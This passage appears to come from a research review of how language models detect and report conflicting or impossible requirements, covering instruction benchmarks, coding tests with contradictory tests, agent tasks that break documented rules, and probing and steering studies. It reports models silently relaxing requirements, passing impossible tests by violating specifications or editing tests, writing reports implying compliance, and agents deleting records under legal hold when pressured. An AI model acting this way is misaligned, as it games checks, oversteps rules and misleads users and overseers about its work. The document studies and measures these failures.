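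He and colleagues first asked 18 models whether each instruction contained a conflict, and included the 100 conflict-free originals. They scored the answers with F1, a measure that falls when a model misses conflicts or reports ones that aren't there. DeepSeek-R1 did best with 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 87.3%. A program that always answered "yes" would average about 66%, so Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 67.1%, was hardly better.

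Next, they gave six models instructions with one to six conflicts and had them carry out the task. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning any conflict in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned a conflict in 45%, more than any other model. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in 9% it chose a resolution and said so. DeepSeek-R1 usually didn't mention the conflicts, even though it had the best detection score.

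A detection score and a rate of mentions measure different things, so the gap between them has no precise meaning. In a fairer comparison, He and colleagues also gave four models the same 100 instructions, each containing one conflict, with and without an opening prompt to check for conflicts and ask about any they found.

| Model | Detection score (F1) | Mentioned the conflict unprompted | Asked about it when told to check | Asked about a conflict-free instruction when told to check |
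|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 2% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.6% | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 18% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.0% | 4% | 84% | 22% |

Telling a model to check for conflicts prevents most silent failures but leads to many unnecessary questions. With the prompt, GPT-4o went from mentioning two conflicts in 100 to asking about 96, so inability to find them doesn't explain why it rarely mentioned them without the prompt. The last column shows that the prompt also led models to question instructions that had no conflicts, which none of the four did without it.

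Some models acknowledged conflicts more often when a request contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of replies when the request had one or two conflicts, and in 64% when it had five or six. A person who makes a single mistake in a long request is therefore less likely to be told about it than one who makes many.

When a model resolves a conflict silently, the order of the constraints affects which one it follows. He et al. tested three of the conflict types with the new constraint placed before or after the original, and models were more likely to satisfy whichever came later. Following the later constraint may be sensible when someone changes their mind halfway through a request, but it is arbitrary when the order has no meaning. Models can also break a requirement for reasons unrelated to the conflict. They broke length constraints more often than any other type even when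 nothing conflicted, so a 60-word checklist could come from a model that ignored the limit.

### Plans that cannot work

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 models newer than those in ConInstruct, which date from 2024 and 2025. The models did 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with a simulated user who could answer questions and request revisions. Each model did every task three times, and another language model classified its behavior. When requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered a feasible alternative, with some exceptions among the smaller versions. Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often changed or violated a requirement without making this clear.

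The difference from GPT-4o's near-total silence is encouraging, but the two studies don't directly measure progress. A trip that exceeds its budget is easier to notice than a stray demand about the wording of an email, and the agents in AgentHabit could hold a conversation. The classifier also agreed with most of the human annotators in only about 84% of cases across all the behaviors Song and colleagues examined.

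*How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) compares AI tools with human travel agents. The human agents questioned infeasible requests and proposed alternatives. The AI tools rarely did, so travelers often discovered the problem only after they had a plan.

*HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search for social services, includes a case that shows how silently relaxing a requirement can harm the user. A simulated user needs a service in a particular ZIP code and time window, but nothing matches. The user has an acceptable fallback and will reveal it if asked. The agent searches a wider area without asking. Someone who could have come at another time may then get an appointment too far away to reach.

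Agents perform better when the task explicitly allows them to refuse. For *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 800 trip requests based on an artificial database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. A program can prove that 267 of the requests are impossible. A third of these name something that doesn't exist, a third require a direct flight that isn't in the database, and a third set a budget below the cheapest possible trip. An agent gets credit on an impossible request only if it refuses and identifies the correct cause.

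OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did so for 97.0% of the impossible requests, while the median of the 15 models was 84.3% and the lowest was 23.2%. GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for only 46.2% of the solvable requests. Recognizing these impossible trips is easier than planning a possible one, partly because a database search is enough to find that a hotel or flight is missing. Only the budget cases require the agent to add up the costs of several requirements.

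The scoring rule would also give no credit to an agent that found the cheapest trip and said how far the trip exceeded the budget, although many travelers would prefer that to a refusal. TREK therefore measures whether agents can diagnose an impossible request, but not how well they help the traveler change it.

### Problems that a solver can prove infeasible

For some scheduling and allocation problems, a program called a solver can prove that no solution exists and isolate the conflict. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes how commercial solvers find an *irreducible infeasible subset*, a group of constraints that conflict together but would stop conflicting if any one were removed. In the checklist example, the group consists of at most 49 words, at least 60 items, and at least one word per item.

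Solvers can then repair the problem by allowing constraints to bend at a price. Let s be the number of words over the limit and t the number of missing items. The solver looks for the cheapest repair:

minimize a·s + b·t, subject to words ≤ 49 + s, items ≥ 60 − t, and words ≥ items

Here a is the penalty for each extra word and b is the penalty for each missing item, and s and t must add up to at least 11. If a is smaller, the solver returns the full list, and if b is smaller, it returns the 49-item list. If a and b are equal, it may also return 55 items in 55 words. That compromise breaks both requirements, so it is not in the valid answer set, but some people would prefer it.

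The calculation shows explicitly how the requirements are relaxed, but someone still has to choose a and b. According to *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis*, most existing methods focus on making the smallest change and often overlook the user's preferences.

Adding a language model can hide the relaxation again. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model turns a business problem into equations for a solver. If the solver finds the equations infeasible, the tool returns the error to the language model for revision. This helps when the model has made a mistake in the equations. But if the user's own constraints conflict, any revision that produces a solution must have changed the problem. *ORPilot* proposes a classifier to distinguish the two cases and a diagnostic step that would report the smallest conflict in ordinary language.

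*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models could recognize, without a solver, that a task's requirements cannot all be met. One task is to match two groups, such as workers and jobs, according to each side's preferences. A matching is *weakly stable* if no worker and job both strictly prefer each other to their current matches. It is *super stable* if no worker and job that are not matched to each other both like each other at least as much as their current matches. If there are two workers and two jobs, and each is indifferent between the two options, every complete matching is weakly stable but none is super stable.

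Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had trouble both finding solutions and recognizing when none existed. Giving them an explicit option to report that there was no solution helped them recognize impossible cases, but it also led them to reject more solvable ones. The checking prompt in ConInstruct had the same effect.

In another version, the models only had to choose from a list of ready-made matchings. When they chose wrongly, they almost always picked one with a weaker form of the requested property. For example, when asked for super stability, they picked a matching with strong stability, a standard between weak and super. Hosseini and colleagues also found that the models' explanations often implied that their choice met a standard it violated. A user who relied on the explanation wouldn't know that the model had relaxed the requirement.

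Training can help models detect impossible tasks, although they may still misjudge these more often than solvable ones. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) tests a model fine-tuned to recognize infeasible problems. In one test that differed from its training data, the model had to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points matched. It was right on 94.4% of the solvable networks and 81.6% of the unsolvable ones.

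### Programs whose tests contradict the specification

In programming tasks, a computer can check which requirement a model has broken. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes their tests, the small programs that check whether code works. A *one-off* change replaces one expected result with a wrong one, so that a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. A *conflicting* change keeps the right result and adds a wrong one, so the tests contradict each other as well as the specification. In both cases, a model can pass every test only by violating the written specification or by editing the tests, which is forbidden.

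The main prompts give the specification priority, unlike the instructions in ConInstruct. If the model finds a flawed test, it is supposed to stop, explain the flaw and leave the tests unmodified. Zhong and colleagues measure how often a model passes the impossible tests anyway, which they call its cheating rate. On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

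The wording of the prompt could change the rate substantially. On the conflicting versions of the shorter problems, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loose prompt that asked it to follow the specification and pass all tests, and 1% under the strict prompt. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Zhong and colleagues then let models respond to the conflict by submitting a set phrase, which flagged the task for a human and ended the run. This reduced GPT-5's violation rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. In the standard set-up, the prompt told the model to stop at a flawed test, but the software kept reporting failures and allowed up to ten submissions. Some violations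 may therefore have occurred because models had no proper way to stop as instructed.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model reports conflicts well, because it can fail an impossible test without telling anyone about the conflict. Some of the modified SWE-bench tasks are also faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of the 348 one-off versions and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the changes had broken the test files, for example by preventing them from compiling. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1, the safety report published with the model, also covers impossible tasks, but Zhong and colleagues note that it doesn't disclose how Anthropic built or scored them.

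In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) measured violations and reporting separately. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the specification. In one task, a function must ignore case and punctuation when it checks for palindromes, but a test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". In the prompt, they instructed the model to follow the specification and said that the task is accepted when all tests pass, but they didn't say which matters more.

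| Model | Runs with a violation | Violations clearly explained to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | none to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | none to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The two Claude models reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 runs. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus broke the rules equally often, but Kimi usually explained what it had done. Kimi's reports are close to the stated relaxation in the checklist example, since the prompt didn't rank the two demands. Gemini's runs are silent commitments at best, since over half of its reports implied that the code followed the specification.

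Here, as in ConInstruct, the tested models often recognized a conflict without clearly reporting it. Two language models judged the reasoning and final report in all 467 runs with a violation. They found that the model being tested recognized the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of these runs, but explained it clearly in its report in only 30%. In another 25%, it disclosed the conflict in part, often in neutral terms such as a "compatibility value" that wouldn't alert most readers.

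Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction that gave the specification priority, and none of the seven models committed a violation in 280 runs. In 279 of them, the model left the bad test failing and reported the conflict. Five of these models had committed violations in 88% of the matching earlier runs. In the same instruction, Ozer and Nti told the models to explain the conflict and said that reporting one was acceptable, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stated priority alone.

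### Instructions that a documented rule forbids

The stakes are higher when an agent can change real data. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent has to bring a collection of records below a size limit. Even after it deletes everything the rules allow, the collection is too large, and the remaining records are under a legal hold. The agent can always stop and report the problem.

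Across four models, agents broke the rule in 29.2% of runs. When the researchers told them not to leave the task unfinished, and reminded them up to six times when they tried to stop, the rate doubled to 58.3%. The one commercial model's rate rose from zero to 27.1%. Agents were under some pressure even without these instructions, because the underlying software already told them to keep working until the task was complete.

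Lee and colleagues also varied how a simulated user responded while the added pressure was in place. The three open-weight models broke the rule in 68.8% of runs with no user present and in 65.3% when the user told them to "just handle it". The rate fell to 41.7% when the user asked the models whether they were confident in their last action and why. These questions didn't mention the rule or any danger, so the agents already had the information they needed to stop.

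## Does a model register a conflict that its answer leaves out?

Models often register the conflict, at least in part. Researchers can usually predict from a model's internal activations whether a question is faulty, even when the model answers as if nothing were wrong. But many of these predictions are only moderately accurate, and some of their accuracy comes from the wording of the question or from text the model has already written. The clearest evidence that models leave out conflicts they have found is still what they write in their reasoning or when asked about the conflict.

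### How a probe works

Researchers train a probe on activations from many questions with known labels, such as "solvable" and "unsolvable". The usual kind, called logistic regression, multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and offset b until p tends to be high for unsolvable questions and low for solvable ones, without changing the language model. Probes are deliberately simple. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that a simple probe picks up what an activation encodes, while a more powerful one might learn to do the task itself.

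The usual metric is the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, measured on questions outside the training set. The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random unsolvable question above a random solvable one. Suppose a probe gives three unsolvable questions scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two solvable ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The unsolvable question ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

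### Separate signals for the fault and the verdict

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two probes for each of seven models. They used the problems from ReliableMath and recorded activations at 20 evenly spaced tokens in each response.

The first probe predicts whether the dataset labels the problem as solvable, which Xiros and colleagues call "knowledge". The second predicts the model's verdict, which is whether its response treats the problem as solvable. They call this "verbalization". A larger language model labeled the verdicts and agreed almost perfectly with two human annotators on a sample of 100.

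| Model | Solvability probe (AUC) | Verdict probe (AUC) | Similarity of the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 |
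| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 |

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Xiros and colleagues conclude from these values that models represent solvability and the verdict separately. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine very close to 0, so these values also show that the two signals overlap considerably. Two probes trained for the same property on different samples wouldn't match exactly either, so a cosine below 1 is weak evidence of separate signals.

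Xiros and colleagues then made the prompts progressively more suggestive. They first allowed the answer "unsolvable", then added that the problem was very likely unsolvable, and finally also specified whether it contained a contradiction or lacked information. In all seven models, abstention on unsolvable problems rose as the cues became stronger. It stayed low on solvable problems, which were never paired with the final prompt. Across all prompts, between 23% and 46% of each model's responses gave the verdict "unsolvable", although about four-fifths of the problems were unsolvable.

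The next table shows how often each probe's prediction changed on unsolvable problems when the prompt said that the problem was very likely unsolvable.

| Model | Only the verdict prediction changed | Only the solvability prediction changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 36.6% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 29.5% | 8.6% | 11.0% |
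| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 44.1% | 8.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 27.1% | 9.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 40.0% | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |

Under the milder prompt, the verdict prediction alone changed in 19% to 35% of cases and the solvability prediction alone in 7% to 18%. Xiros and colleagues infer that warnings mostly change what a model says about solvability, not its internal understanding. The verdict prediction clearly changed more often, but the contrast is smaller than it appears from the first two columns. When the third column, where both predictions changed, is included, the solvability prediction changed in 15% to 30% of cases under the stronger warning, although the problems were the same. Many changes in the verdict prediction are also unsurprising, because this probe predicts what models declare, and the warnings made them declare more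 problems unsolvable.

The reasoning models provide better evidence. Solvability was detectable near the start of their reasoning, and that signal stayed fairly level. The verdict signal started lower, grew during the reasoning and was strongest in the final response. Warnings also changed the verdict prediction less often during the reasoning than in the response. This pattern fits a model that registers a problem early, with what it will say about the problem determined later.

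### Does the model "know"?

The lowest solvability score, 0.655, means that the probe ranks about a third of the pairs incorrectly. The label also comes from the dataset, and a model's answer can reasonably differ from it. ReliableMath counts the Aimeville problem as unsolvable even though both population figures lead to 73, so a model that had worked this out would appear to have missed that the problem is unsolvable.

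One example from Xiros and colleagues shows that a single score can prove little. The problem is to count the license plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, but it also requires the two letters to be the same. Ignoring "different" for the letters gives 26 × 10 × 9 = 2,340 plates, while ignoring "the same" gives 26 × 25 × 10 × 9 = 58,500. Llama 3.1 8B reached 2,340 without mentioning the conflict, then mistakenly halved that number and answered 1,170, which is wrong whichever condition is ignored.

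The solvability probe gave this response a score of +0.72, on the "unsolvable" side, and the verdict probe gave it −2.59, on the "solved" side. Xiros and colleagues present this as internal recognition without expression. But if +0.72 is the sum inside the formula above, it corresponds to a probability of 67%. In the probe's training data, 81% of the examples were unsolvable, so unless training corrected for the imbalance, a probe that ignored the activations would output a higher probability, 81%.

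A second difficulty is that both probes use activations from the response. Once a model has written "these conditions contradict each other", the activations for later tokens reflect that sentence, and a probe may detect only what a reader could see in the text. The early signal in the reasoning models makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The prompts may also have helped the solvability probe. Xiros and colleagues trained it on pooled responses to all the prompts, and they used the most explicit prompt only with unsolvable problems, so the probe could get those cases right just by recognizing that prompt.

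*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a probe is evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats a classifier using visible features of the prompt, such as its length and keywords. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, made this kind of comparison for five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. He applied the probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe's result could not depend on the answer.

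Wagner used two sets of questions, SelfAware and CREPE. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware differ from the answerable ones in topic and vocabulary. CREPE contains questions that people asked on the discussion site Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. The table gives AUCs for detecting the faulty questions.

| Source of the prediction | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
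| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |

The near-perfect scores on SelfAware come mostly from the dataset, since a simple word count achieves most of the same performance. On CREPE, the probe outscores the word count by 10 to 19 points, which is good evidence of a real but moderate internal signal. However, these questions each contain a single false premise rather than premises that contradict each other.

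The signal on CREPE was also more selective than the model's own replies. Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of the false premises by default. When Wagner instructed it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them but also 57% of the sound questions. When he gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. With the same number of questions chosen at random, it challenged 26% and 20%. So the activations contained information that the model did not use well, even when instructed to look for errors.

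Some other cases have a more ordinary explanation, which is that the knowledge that seems hidden also shows in the model's scores for its possible answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen3 model whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" in all 1,200 trials, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, and the gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.89.

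The model scored "YES" higher when the conclusion was valid, but its overall bias towards "YES" was so strong that it never answered "NO". Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using internal activations, and adding four worked examples to the prompt raised it to 82%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.99 for the probe and 0.98 for the output scores, so the probe added almost nothing to what the output scores already showed. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write free-form answers, ten features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do, which directly challenges studies that take activations from the response.

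### Probes for conflicting sources and instructions

The solvability scores combine contradictions with missing information. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested conflict more directly in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. They collected 5,781 questions whose sources disagree and paired each with a consistent version. They then trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. For most of the six types of conflict, the AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle or later layers. Disagreements over dates and over names shared by several people became detectable earliest, while conflicts that take several steps of reasoning or involve false information became detectable in deeper layers.

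*Hidden conflicts* were harder to detect than open ones. The AUC was high at every layer on a set of science questions in which two conclusions openly disagree. It was lower on a set of logic problems in which the conflict appears only after combining premises, and fell further in the last layers. It stayed near chance for news articles that differ in framing without directly contradicting each other.

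Yang and colleagues made most of the consistent versions by removing evidence, so the probes' high scores could also come partly from detecting shorter prompts. For some conflicts, the removed text was the only part GPT-5 had written, so a probe could partly be detecting GPT-5's writing. Neither cue explains why open conflicts are easier to detect than hidden ones, but both make it hard to tell how much of a score above 0.85 reflects the conflict itself.

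Other probes predict which side of a conflict a model will follow. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports AUCs above 0.89 for predicting which of two conflicting instructions a model will obey. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports 97% accuracy, averaged over the possible outcomes, on a similar task. A classifier that used only facts about the prompt, such as the type of constraint, reached 80%. These results give little evidence of whether a model registers a conflict, because it can favor one instruction over another without registering that the two conflict.

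Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, studied conflicts between a picture, the accompanying text and what the model had learned in training. They used probes to check each token of the reasoning for a conflict. The probes reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99, and the signals were strongest in the middle and later layers.

Token by token, though, the probe missed 46.6% of the tokens involved in a conflict and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Because conflicts involve few tokens, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If 60 tokens in a 1,000-token response involved a conflict, the probe would correctly flag 32 and wrongly flag 106. The probes do show that activations reflect a conflict while it affects the text. But their labels came from a language model that annotated the written reasoning, so they can't reveal a conflict that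 never reached the text.

*TIPS* uses the shape of a model's activations to recognize ill-posed questions before the model starts its reply. It treats the activations of a question's tokens at one layer as a cloud of points and gradually increases the distance at which two points count as connected. Seven numbers describe how quickly the points merge into a single group and whether they form loops along the way. These numbers are the input to a simple classifier.

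Across eight models, TIPS averaged an F1 score of 78.6% at separating ambiguous questions from clear ones, compared with 75.5% for a method that uses seven individual neurons. For sorting questions into nine categories, the averages were 39.4% and 36.6%. Neither comparison includes a classifier based on the wording or length of the question. The data mainly test ambiguity and missing context, and contradiction is only one of the nine categories. The questions in that category come with examples that contradict each other, so the classifier may be detecting their unusual format. The results are therefore modest evidence that activations distinguish unclear questions from clear ones, and very little evidence about conflicting premises.

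### Steering a model towards naming the fault

If a signal influences the reply, changing it should change what the model writes. *Activation steering* tests this by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model runs. In Qwen3 4B Instruct, Xiros and colleagues found that strong steering along the verdict direction, alone or combined with the solvability direction, raised abstention on solvable problems from 1% to roughly 60–80%. They then steered only at tokens where the solvability probe gave a probability above 50%. This prevented most of the unnecessary abstentions and still increased abstention on unsolvable problems.

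The larger Qwen3 Instruct model behaved similarly, although the solvability direction worked best alone there. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, steering shifted the internal signals as intended but had no detectable effect on abstention, so the directions help predict the verdict in those models without controlling it. In the Qwen models, the probe's output determines when to steer, so the selective results show that the probe is a useful detector, but not that the model relies on the same signal without intervention.

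Steering was also unselective in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), where strong steering made models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports a more selective effect on factual questions that models had answered wrongly. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points when the model had been uncertain, but by only 2 to 5 points when it had been confident. If the same holds for conflicting premises, steering would help least when a model confidently commits to one answer without mentioning the conflict, which is when its answers are most misleading.

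TIPS chooses a separate steering direction for each question, based on questions whose activations have a similar shape. The test used only questions that two models had originally answered without acknowledging the ambiguity or missing information. With steering, an average of 51% of replies acknowledged it, compared with 27% for the neuron-based method, though results varied widely between runs. Because the test included no questions that the models had originally handled well, it doesn't show how often the same steering would spoil a good answer. A general disclaimer also counted as success, so a reply did not have to identify the fault.

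### A failure to notice or a failure to say?

A reasoning model's unfinished reasoning may also reveal a conflict that its answer leaves out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted five reasoning models while they worked on unanswerable mathematics problems (*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*). The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Among the responses that ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, more than half could have been correct abstentions if the model had answered at one of the interruptions. The share was lower, but still notable, among responses that invented an answer.

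At each interruption, Liu and colleagues also asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. But asking this tells the model that something is wrong, so it tests whether the model can find a fault it has been told about. Also, most of the questions were unclear or lacked information, and few involved a contradiction.

Liu and colleagues then built a system that monitors the internal signal and intervenes to encourage abstention. In the weakest model, a version of Llama 8B, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, and abstention with a correct reason rose from 14.4% to 53.2%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by about one percentage point. The model evidently already had much of what it needed to explain what was wrong with the unanswerable problems.

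When premises openly contradict each other or requirements are incompatible, a model that commits to one answer without mentioning the conflict usually seems to have registered it. Models name far more conflicts when told to check for them, but the instruction may cause a model to look for a conflict it had not registered, or may only make it more willing to object. Ozer and Nti's coding agents provide stronger evidence, because their reasoning shows that they had usually found the conflict before they wrote reports that left it unclear.

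When a conflict is hidden, a model that leaves it out of its answer has more often failed to notice it. Instruction-tuned models almost never gave the expected answer on Islam and colleagues' contradictory chain, and probes are also less accurate when a conflict takes several steps to find. A model that writes its answer immediately may never do the step that would expose the conflict.

A strong internal signal would not be enough for the model to give a full answer. The solvability and conflict probes predict that something is wrong, or at most what kind of problem it is. They don't identify which premises conflict or which answers follow from each way of resolving the conflict. In the license plate question, a model could register that something is wrong without having computed the two valid answers, 2,340 and 58,500.

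## How can a hidden conflict be found and stated?

A model recognizes far more faulty questions when the prompt asks it to judge the question instead of answering it, and training can get the model to apply some of that judgment in ordinary replies. But a model can pass tests of this ability without naming the premises that conflict. A solver can identify those premises exactly and work out the answer under every hypothesis. However, it needs the question written as formulas, and language models often remove or introduce a conflict when they translate it.

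### Judging the question before answering it

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's response depends on what the prompt asks for. Its dataset, FaultyScience, contains 15,808 faulty science questions built from material that about 100 students contributed. About 36% of the questions contain inconsistencies, and the rest are nonsensical, lack information or state something false. The 1,000 test questions come from the 2,610 that two annotators both considered unsolvable.

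The plain prompt asked only for an answer. Another added a hint that the model should say so if a problem with the question prevented an answer. The judging prompt asked whether the question had such a problem and why. The table shows the share of faulty questions that each model recognized. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Plain prompt | With the hint | Judging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
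| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The last column probably overstates how well the models recognize faulty questions. Ahn and colleagues tested the judging prompt only on faulty questions, so a model that called every question faulty would score 100%. False alarms are a real risk, since similar instructions led models in other studies to object to many sound questions.

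In 646 pairs of replies, GPT-4 found the fault when judging but not when answering. In about 35% of these pairs, it answered by doing the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered only the part of the question that made sense.

One question describes a program that labels cases as positive or negative. Half the cases are positive. The program's accuracy is 95%, its precision (the share of its positive labels that are right) is 90%, and its recall (the share of positive cases it finds) is 85%. The task is to compute F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). GPT-4 answered 0.874 under the plain prompt, but under the judging prompt it said that the figures can't all be true. It was right, because a program that misses 15% of the positive cases mislabels at least 7.5% of all cases, while a program with 95% accuracy mislabels only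 5%.

But F1 depends only on precision and recall, so it is still 0.874 if the mistake is in the accuracy or in the even split. The most useful reply would point out the conflict and give that F1. Ahn and colleagues count a reply as successful only if it recognizes the fault and doesn't answer a corrected question, so this reply would probably fail.

Ahn and colleagues propose a remedy, DeIllusionLLM, in which the first token of the model's reply is a marker that commits it to either judging the question or answering it. To make the training data, they gave each question to a model twice, once with the plain prompt and once with the judging prompt, and put the matching marker in front of each reply. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B on both replies.

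Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. In an ordinary average over a long reply, a single marker would hardly count, so Ahn and colleagues score it separately:

loss for a reply = loss on the marker + average loss on the other tokens

loss for a question = loss for the diagnosis + 0.6 × loss for the answer

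Training Qwen2.5 72B on its own replies raised the share of faulty questions it recognized under the plain prompt from 10.8% to 67.8%. Its accuracy fell by about one percentage point on a set of 187 questions about causation, and by less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Training it on GPT-4's replies instead gave a recognition rate of only 42.7%.

Ahn and colleagues give details of false alarms only for the version trained on GPT-4's replies. That version responded with a diagnosis to 12.8% of the causation questions, which are sound, and to none of the GPQA questions. It chose the diagnosis marker more often, for 32% of the causation questions and 20% of the GPQA questions, but then usually answered the question anyway.

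The training data may explain this. Each training question comes with both a diagnosis and an answer, so the model can't learn from the data when to choose which. For each question, the loss on the markers is lowest when the model chooses the diagnosis with probability 1 / (1 + 0.6), or 62.5%. Adding sound questions with only answers would teach the distinction more directly.

### Training on solvable and unsolvable problems

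*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on both solvable and unsolvable problems. Its dataset, UnsolvableQA, has 637 training problems, of which 289 are unsolvable, and 899 test problems. The mathematics problems are based on AIME, an American high-school competition.

To make an unsolvable version of a problem, Peng and colleagues start with one that a DeepSeek reasoning model can solve. The model plans a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by changing a step of the solution to violate a mathematical axiom. A language model then writes a new problem from that plan. DeepSeek-R1 checks the new problem for a contradiction, first without the plan and then, if it finds none, with it. The researchers also check the final test set by hand.

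In one example, N is the greatest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. The solver has to find N, which is 5694, divide it by 1,000, and add the quotient and the remainder to get 5 + 694 = 699. The contradictory version adds the premise that N and this sum leave the same remainder when divided by 7. The remainders are actually 3 and 6, but the conflict stays hidden until the problem is almost solved.

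The rest of the dataset consists of puzzles, such as mazes with an obstacle that blocks every route. Programs verify that the puzzles meant to be unsolvable have no solution.

Peng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Reply | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | +1 |
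| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

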